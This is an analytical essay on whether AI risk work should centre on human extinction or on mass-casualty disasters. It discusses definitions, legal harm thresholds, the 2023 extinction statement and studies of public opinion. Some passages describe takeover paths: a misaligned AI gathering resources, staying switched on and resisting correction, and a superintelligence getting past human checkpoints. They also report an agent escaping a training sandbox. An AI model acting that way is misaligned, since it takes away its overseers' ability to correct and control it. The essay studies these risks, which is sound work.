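# Extinction or Mass-Casualty Harm: Which Should Set AI Risk Priorities?

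## What separates a catastrophe from an existential catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters of very different sizes, and people working to prevent them disagree about which to prioritize. Some focus on outcomes that humanity could never undo, chiefly human extinction and a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Others focus on disasters that would kill thousands or millions of people but leave survivors to rebuild, such as an engineered epidemic or a war that AI helps to escalate. US states and AI companies have included mass-casualty disasters in their laws and policies, specifying numbers of deaths and dollar amounts. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, and much of it is about what terms mean.

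### The basic terms

Extinction means the death of every human being. An AI system might cause it by designing and releasing several pathogens, either in pursuit of its own goals or on the orders of a murderous group. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. This could happen without any deaths if AI systems came to run the factories, armies and ministries, and people could no longer switch them off or overrule them.

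An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A dictatorship that used AI surveillance and AI soldiers to permanently control the whole world would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people were still alive. A sub-existential catastrophe causes mass deaths or vast damage, but humanity can still recover from it. An example would be terrorists using AI to design a virus that kills 20 million people.

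An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover. A disaster could kill most people on Earth without being existential, provided the survivors rebuilt, while a bloodless takeover could be existential if it were permanent. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on threats from asteroids to nuclear war, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) sort risks by scope (from one person to all future generations) and intensity (from barely noticeable to terminal), with existential risks at the extreme of both. They point out that societies usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it a few times, which they cannot do with existential disasters.

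A catastrophe can still lead to an existential catastrophe. Researchers use the term existential risk factor for an event or condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely but isn't one itself. One way a smaller disaster can lead to an existential one is escalation, in which a limited attack, accident or crisis grows into a much larger conflict.

Other terms describe the cause of a harm rather than its size. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI, and the extra ability they gain from it is called uplift. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot stop. The two can overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the judgements of 272 experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had one category for harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and another for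 dangerous capabilities that could do damage through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The definitions allow either misuse or loss of control to lead to mass casualties or extinction, although people often pair misuse with the first and loss of control with the second. For example, a cult could use AI to try to kill everyone, and an AI system outside human control could kill sixty people and then stop working.

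Rules for AI developers use two kinds of threshold. A harm threshold is a number of deaths, injuries or dollars of damage above which a law or policy applies. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, checked by testing, that triggers safeguards before any harm occurs; the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen might be one. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses both. Its harm threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also requires large frontier developers, the big companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a risk on that scale. Developers can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but they have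 to infer from the results whether that help could lead to 50 deaths.

### A ladder of severity

Lawmakers, companies and scholars have put their cut-offs in very different places:

- More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage: "catastrophic risk" in California and New York law.
- Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.
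- More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses: the top score on the five-point scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts.
- 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion in losses: a clear case of a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic, though not a cut-off.
- A tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people: the threshold of Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report that the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation published.
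- All of humanity: the only outcome that the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls an existential risk.

New York is on the lowest rung because its RAISE Act copies California's definition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Later writers have made the 10-million-death threshold firmer than it was. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, reported that the book defines global catastrophes as events causing at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and *Extinction of the human species* attributes the same figures to it as a proposed threshold. The book's editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, define a global catastrophe only loosely, as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They say that a disaster with 10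 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and that one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not, but they call the definition vague between those points and decline to set a precise cut-off. An AI-enabled attack that killed a million people would therefore be a borderline case on their account, and the book does not support excluding it.

Many disasters have killed at least 10 million people. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the 1918 influenza. A death toll of a tenth of humanity is much harder to reach. The 1918 influenza killed at most half that share, as many as one person in twenty, according to a HuffPost article on the 2016 report, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer one in six. Humanity recovered from all of these,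 which is some evidence that a disaster can kill a large share of people without being existential. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because we could not have survived to observe a disaster that ended our species.

Definitions of catastrophe set different ratios of financial damage to deaths, so two people can agree that an event was "catastrophic" and mean very different things. California's law pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues' scale pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear case of a global catastrophe pairs $10 trillion with 10 million deaths, or $1 million per death. An AI-driven cyberattack that cost the world $150 billion and killed nobody would exceed California's damage figure 150 times over and earn the top severity score on Saeri and colleagues' scale, but it would fall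 far short of Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion.

Counting deaths also requires deciding what counts as one event. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares a train disaster at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, which few would call a catastrophe. Some definitions explain the difference by how concentrated the deaths are. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that could kill more people at once is more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths outranks one certain death. Other definitions that Stefánsson reviews count any outcome below a certain level of value as a catastrophe, or require a sudden break with the normal run of events. California's "single incident" wording is closest to the definitions based on concentration. An AI product that contributed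 to several hundred deaths one at a time, over several years, would probably never meet it.

The worst weakness of a severity scale based on deaths is that it has no level for disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues tried to add one by giving "authoritarian lock-in" the same top score as a million deaths, but they acknowledged that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million. Adjusting the number will not settle the matter, because a permanent takeover could kill very few people or very many, and its permanence does not depend on how many it kills.

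### Rival definitions of existential catastrophe

Critch avoids the difficulty by using "existential risk" only for extinction. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, his reason is that people can argue at length about which futures are as bad as extinction, whereas extinction itself is fairly easy to recognise. There are still unclear cases, such as whether humanity would have died out if everyone replaced themselves with digital copies of their own minds. He calls other risks of that order "societal-scale risks", because he doesn't want the people working on them to be divided over whether they are worse than extinction.

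Most of the literature uses the wider sense, which can be defined in several ways. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with extinction. Humanity will end eventually, whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can qualify. And if other beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling replaced humanity, an impartial observer might not see a catastrophe. This leads her to the definition "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under that definition, AI systems that killed every human would not have caused an existential catastrophe if they were intelligent and sentient and survived. Greaves rejects the definition as too narrow because it leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much, such as a technologically advanced dictatorship that rules the world permanently.

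A natural repair is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The dictatorship now counts, but only if it really does last, and nobody living under it could be sure of that. Greaves therefore prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each is on the evidence. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

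E(now) − E(if C) > α × [E(now) − E(if X)]

where E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(if C) is what it would be if C happened, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

To illustrate, suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and that of immediate extinction is 0. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If life under the regime is grim, with a future worth 5, and an overthrow would restore the full 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The loss is 94, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. Now suppose that AI systems take over and keep people comfortable but powerless, in a future worth 40, again with a 1% chance of escape. The expected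 value falls to about 41, and the loss of 59 is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Whether survival without control counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on the definition, the value of α, and how good life without control would be.

Greaves adds that the loss must be permanent and that the event must cause it, not merely reveal it. If people living under an unbreakable dictatorship learned that it was unbreakable, their hopes would collapse, but the catastrophe would have happened years before.

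The best-known definitions refer instead to potential. The philosopher Toby Ord writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Bostrom's later work uses similar wording. Greaves argues that if potential means the best future that remains possible, then the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow has destroyed none of it, because that future is still possible, though very unlikely. She concludes that "potential" makes sense only as another name for expected value. If she is right, people who use the two terms can mean the same thing, but only if they have settled what they mean by potential, which many readers will not have done.

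### Three separate disputes

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about which outcome is worst, which outcome safety work should aim to prevent, and which outcome laws and public statements should name. People tend to conflate these three questions in public debate.

Ranking outcomes is mostly a matter of ethics. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a disaster humanity can recover from depends on how much weight one gives to the lives of people who might exist in the future. Deciding what to work on also depends on how likely each disaster is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it. Bostrom and Cirkovic think researchers can legitimately consider the chance of finding a solution as well as the importance of the problem. Although they wanted to encourage the study of existential risk, they chose to make their book about the wider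 class of global catastrophes. They also note that on many theories that add up everyone's welfare, doing the most good means, in practice, minimising existential risk. Someone who holds such a theory can less easily separate how she ranks outcomes from what she aims to do, but she still has to find out which work reduces existential risk most, and that might be work on smaller disasters.

Which harm to name depends on what a regulator can apply and what the public will listen to. California's legislators listed loss of control among their reasons for SB 53, but they set the law's threshold at 50 casualties.

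A virologist who advises a state legislature on AI might believe that extinction would be far worse than any other outcome, since it would prevent every later generation from existing. She might still spend her working week on systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, because she knows how to build them and has no idea how to prevent an AI takeover. Those systems could stop an AI-assisted attack that would otherwise kill a million people. If legislators asked her what number of deaths to put in a bill, she might say 50, because a court can establish that many deaths without hearing arguments about the fate of the species. These positions are consistent, so it would be wrong to conclude from her testimony that she doesn't worry about extinction, or from her ethics that she must want the law to mention it.

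## The 2023 extinction statement, its critics, and studies of what extinction talk does

On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Much of the public argument over whether extinction is the right outcome to name has been about this sentence.

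### Who signed, and what a signature shows

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies among the signatories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Other signatories include Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, but not Meta's leaders.

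The center kept the statement short deliberately. It wrote in a preamble that people were already discussing a broad range of AI risks but could still find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. It hoped that a succinct statement would make this easier and let worried experts see how many others were worried too. The center did not explain in the preamble or the press release why the sentence names extinction rather than, say, catastrophe or loss of control. Critch reserved "existential risk" for extinction because people can agree that everyone's death would be terrible without first settling which other futures are as bad, and the center may have had the same reason. A longer text that named a cause or a remedy would probably also have lost some signatures.

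A signature shows that someone was willing to endorse the sentence in public, but not how likely they thought extinction was, how soon they thought it might come, or what they would give up to prevent it. Someone could sign whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two. Someone who worried more about AI-assisted epidemics could also sign, because the sentence calls extinction a global priority without ranking it above the others. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed, and two years later she published one of the more careful criticisms of treating extinction as the main concern of AI safety. Researchers who disagreed had nothing to sign, so the list also can't show what share of the field agreed.

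### The main objections

The statement names no mechanism, and some critics could not think of one. Andrew Ng (2023), a prominent computer scientist, wrote in *Existential Risk?*, an open letter to his readers, that he respected several of the signatories but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He promised to talk to people who thought otherwise.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two paths to existential catastrophe that researchers have proposed. In the first, people use AI to make weapons or accidentally cause a disaster with it. They cite researchers who used an AI system built to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. In the second, developers fail to specify exactly what they want, and the system pursues a goal they didn't intend. Gathering resources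 and staying switched on help it with almost any goal. It improves itself until it far surpasses people, and then resists their attempts to correct it. Both paths answer Ng's question, but the weapons path has more evidence behind it. That evidence, however, concerns weapons that could kill many people, and killing everyone is far harder.

A more developed version of the objection accepts that a path exists but holds that people could block it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, points out that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence (an AI system generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task) would therefore have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Reaching that point would take a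 long time, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step. They would also have a chance to intervene over giving AI systems control of weapons of mass destruction.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed, because it could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and find resources on its own. This reply depends heavily on defining superintelligence as much better than people at planning and persuasion. The two sides disagree less about what people could do before a superintelligence exists. Swoboda and colleagues describe the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development as an application of the checkpoint idea.

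A recent case gives some support to both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. People noticed the problem and stopped, as Richards and colleagues would have predicted. But OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is a reason to doubt that every developer would do the same.

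Other critics doubt that preventing extinction is urgent. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in reply on the day the statement came out. They allowed that AI might be making extinction more likely, but argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres. If the danger depended on some future scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues suspected the signatories believed, then harms already under way, such as growing inequality and threats to freedom, should come first.

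Their point about timing was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development because he worried that AI might soon be able to build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. He also delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. That is far less than shutting down a data centre, but it makes it harder to argue that Amodei didn't mean what he signed.

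Lazar and colleagues also argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do much earlier. This objection is about the cause of extinction, which the statement doesn't specify. Extinction "from AI" could include a cult using AI to design several pathogens. But the objection does matter for choosing which harms to target. Most people who misuse AI will not be trying to kill everyone, and most of those who try would presumably fail, so work against misuse will mostly prevent catastrophes short of extinction.

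Richards and colleagues argue that urgent problems should come first because governments can pass only so many laws each year and researchers can attend to only so many problems. They note that society spends little on deflecting asteroids, although one could wipe us out, because the chance is low and other problems are pressing. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an outcome treated as infinitely bad outweighs everything else, however improbable. But one can prioritise extinction without treating it as infinitely bad, and the comparison works only if the probability is tiny. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%, which may be badly wrong but isn't tiny.

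Richards and colleagues accept that AI could be implicated in the deaths of millions of people, for example through a fault in an automated nuclear strike system. They think flawed systems of limited intelligence are more likely than superintelligent ones to cause such deaths. In effect, they are defending work on sub-existential catastrophes, surveillance, disinformation and economic disruption against an emphasis on extinction.

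In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked critics why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. Caring about both is hard to object to, but this doesn't answer the argument from scarcity, because a parliament that cares about both may still have time for only one bill.

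Lazar and colleagues also distrusted the company leaders who signed the statement. They thought these leaders were the people best placed to use AI to accumulate wealth and power, and that the regulations the leaders had proposed would entrench them further. Ng suspected that work on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons took regulators' time away from privacy, transparency and antitrust rules, which would be less convenient for technology companies.

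Swoboda and colleagues answer that many signatories were academics and civil-society figures who didn't share the companies' interests, and that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down the dangers of their products. They aren't neutral themselves, since Risto Uuk, one of the seven, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. But divisions between and within the companies also weaken the objection. Meta's leaders didn't sign the statement, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, was publicly sceptical of speculative predictions about AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, co-wrote the *Noema* essay, while other Google executives signed the statement. And a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. Suspicion of the companies' motives is a better reason to examine the rules they propose than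 to ignore their warnings.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are already fixing today's unreliable systems. Kasirzadeh adds that this focus can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and can make practical legislators wary of what sounds like science fiction.

Her evidence comes from a review of 383 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential works. They sorted the papers by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the mistakes models make when their data are faulty or unusual. According to Kasirzadeh, only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction.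 About two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

The review shows that safety research covers much more than extinction, but not that extinction talk has held the rest of the field back. A search for "robust" was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on extinction appears. They also found that the number of papers had grown since 2016, which would be surprising if extinction talk were crowding engineers out. Their search ended on November 1, 2023, five months after the statement, which was too early to detect any effect it had.

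Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence. She expects safety engineering to develop step by step, as early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules. But aviation improved by learning from crashes, and as Bostrom and Cirkovic point out, humanity can't learn from an existential disaster that way. The analogy therefore fits disasters we could survive much better. Some people defend extinction talk because it focuses attention and funding. Kasirzadeh replies that this focus does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. She adds that visible short-term safety gains could help sustain investment in work on existential risk.

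### Does extinction talk distract people from other harms?

Several of these objections rest on the factual claim that attention to extinction takes attention away from other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

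Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential threats. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were none, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

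| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
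| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

People who read about existential threats came to see AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably become less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they became slightly more convinced that AI could cause such harms.

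The paper's title is stronger than these results support. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped there, they might have reported some evidence of distraction, but they ran a larger experiment and the effect did not reappear. They describe the results on immediate harms as mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary.

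Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone who had pictured every human dying would presumably rate it as worse than biased software or lost jobs, so some participants may not have been thinking of literal extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave out the comparison that matters most for choosing between extinction and mass-casualty harm. The immediate harms that participants worried about most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people doesn't fit well with those, and it isn't extinction either. We therefore can't tell from the results whether reading about extinction makes people care less about such an attack.

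Short survey experiments also cannot show what happens to budgets and legislation. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a foundation that gives a grant to one group has less left for the next. The participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, while a legislator might hear about extinction from lobbyists and constituents for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but not as settling what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

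There is less evidence on institutions. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that funders continued to support AI ethics organisations, and that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady. The California example is weaker now that the state has enacted SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk, but one such law doesn't show that legislators neglected anything else. A proper test would need to track grants, hearings and bills for several years, and separate the effect of extinction talk from the effect of ChatGPT, which made people more interested in every kind of AI risk.

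The public may have paid too little attention to extinction for it to have been much of a distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that very few people had ever searched the internet for "AI extinction", despite the statement and other widely reported warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. These figures suggest that extinction has not captured public attention, contrary to the beliefs of some critics and the hopes of some campaigners.

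### Agreement without mobilisation

In polls, most Americans agree with the statement. The think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults within days of the statement's publication and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two other surveys that used the same wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The undergraduates are a small and unusual group, so their answers are not evidence that agreement fell nationally.

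Agreeing with the statement commits people to little. In the Rethink Priorities poll, about two-thirds of people said they worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. People can reasonably think extinction unlikely and still want governments to prevent it. But Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies that would put AI on a par with pandemics or nuclear weapons.

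Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other issues mattered more, often climate change. These respondents share the critics' concern about priorities, though many of them would prioritize a problem outside AI.

Extinction talk can change the minds of people who come to listen. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and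 two lowered them. The survey is weak evidence about the general public because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, they had just heard an hour of argument when they answered again, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

Getting people to act seems harder. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and favour messages about everyday harms, so they had a stake in the outcome, but a separate trial points the same way. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first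 sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms in March 2026 and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

These findings are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's, since someone can become more concerned about extinction after reading about it and still not write to their representative. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build support for rules that reduce AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones, and think campaigners will get further by talking about work and family. They don't conclude that extinction is the wrong thing to prevent, and their tests of which harm campaigners should mention can't show which harm to prioritize.

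They discuss one apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It influenced both public opinion and policy, although it too was about destruction on an enormous scale. Their explanation is that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a warning about an AI-assisted epidemic might work better than one about extinction, because almost every adult remembers COVID-19. That is a guess, but a trial comparing the two messages could settle it fairly cheaply.

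### From extinction to control

Several prominent warnings since 2023 have focused more on people losing control than on people dying. In October 2025, signatories of a public statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from the same period. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, and a majority did not support developing human-level systems until they were proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, and it is easy to agree that a product should be proven safe first.

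A year later, Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The prospectus said that AI systems might act harmfully and at scale without human intervention, and that people might misuse the company's models for cyberattacks or in biology. It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, a concern that applies only to disasters with survivors who could make claims. The phrase "catastrophic or existential" covers both mass-casualty harm and extinction without ranking them, which suits a document meant to list every serious risk. Companies selling shares face much more legal risk from omitting an important risk than from including an improbable one, so the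 warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks these outcomes are.

The clearest change of emphasis came from OpenAI. On November 30, 2026, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment. Altman had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Constantin reports that he and Brockman now said OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether rather than let it take away people's control of the future, and that they asked every leading AI company to make the same commitment.

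They proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They favoured measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

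The suspicion that Lazar and colleagues voiced in 2023 applies to this proposal too. A company that suggests both the limit and the way to measure it could choose terms that suit itself. But a ceiling on capability would restrict the most advanced companies first, so it would be an unusual way to keep smaller rivals out.

Disempowerment was much less prominent in 2023. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed it with malicious use and misinformation as one of the immediate risks that people were already grappling with, and treated the threat to human existence as a separate danger from future systems. He may have meant a milder loss of influence than the permanent one that worries Altman and Brockman.

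The change of wording affects which disasters a warning covers. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, that would be what Altman and Brockman promised to prevent, but not what the 2023 signatories warned about. If a cult used an AI model to design a virus that killed everyone, the signatories' warning would have come true, even though the model never escaped its users' control. If the virus killed 20 million people and humanity recovered, neither text would have named the disaster, although the 2023 statement mentions pandemics as a standard for how seriously to take extinction.

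## Philosophical argument: is extinction a break in the scale?

Philosophers disagree about whether the badness of a disaster rises gradually with the death toll or jumps when nobody is left to recover. If the jump is large enough, a small reduction in the risk of extinction from AI could be worth more than preventing an attack that would kill a million people.

### Parfit's comparison

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

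Parfit's reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If survivors rebuild, the war is a terrible interruption near the start of human history, but if no one survives, the rest of that history is lost. He thought people with quite different values could agree about this. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, and people who care little about total happiness would regret the lost science, art and moral progress.

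Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a similar comparison, with a disaster that kills 80% instead of 99%. Among 213 Britons who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one. This rose to 50% in a group whose instructions mentioned the long-term consequences, and to 77% in a group who read that survivors would eventually enjoy a long and far happier future. Americans answered similarly. Some of the disagreement with Parfit therefore comes from not thinking about future generations, or from doubting that their lives would be good, though half of the people who had just read about the long-term consequences still disagreed with him.

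### What the gap depends on

Parfit's conclusion depends on several assumptions, and anyone who rejects one of them can consider extinction much closer in badness to a war with survivors. One assumption is that the survivors would probably recover. If the 80 million people left by a war that killed 99% of humanity could never rebuild, that war would already have destroyed humanity's future, and killing the rest would add only their deaths.

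The argument also depends on humanity having a long future to lose. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one, but if r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v. So people who think extinction is very likely in every century have less reason to think it would destroy a future of vast value. If each century contains 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, extinction would prevent about 40 billion future lives, five times the death toll of the 99% war. Parfit's ranking still holds in that case, but "very much greater" is an exaggeration.

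The usual way to restore the larger gap is to assume we are in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in each century afterwards, the future is worth about 641v. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak.

The future also has to be good on balance, since someone who expects it to contain mostly suffering could think extinction would be better. Humanity must also be irreplaceable, but Greaves's intelligent and sentient successors might take its place. JKM (2026) argues in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have overemphasized human survival and implicitly given humans a special status.

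Philosophers disagree most about the assumption that lives which never begin count as losses. Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction is the worst realistic outcome, defends this assumption with an example from Jonathan Glover. In the example, a pill makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile, so they become the last generation. Taking the pill harms nobody alive. If it still makes things worse, the reason must be that people who could have had good lives will never exist.

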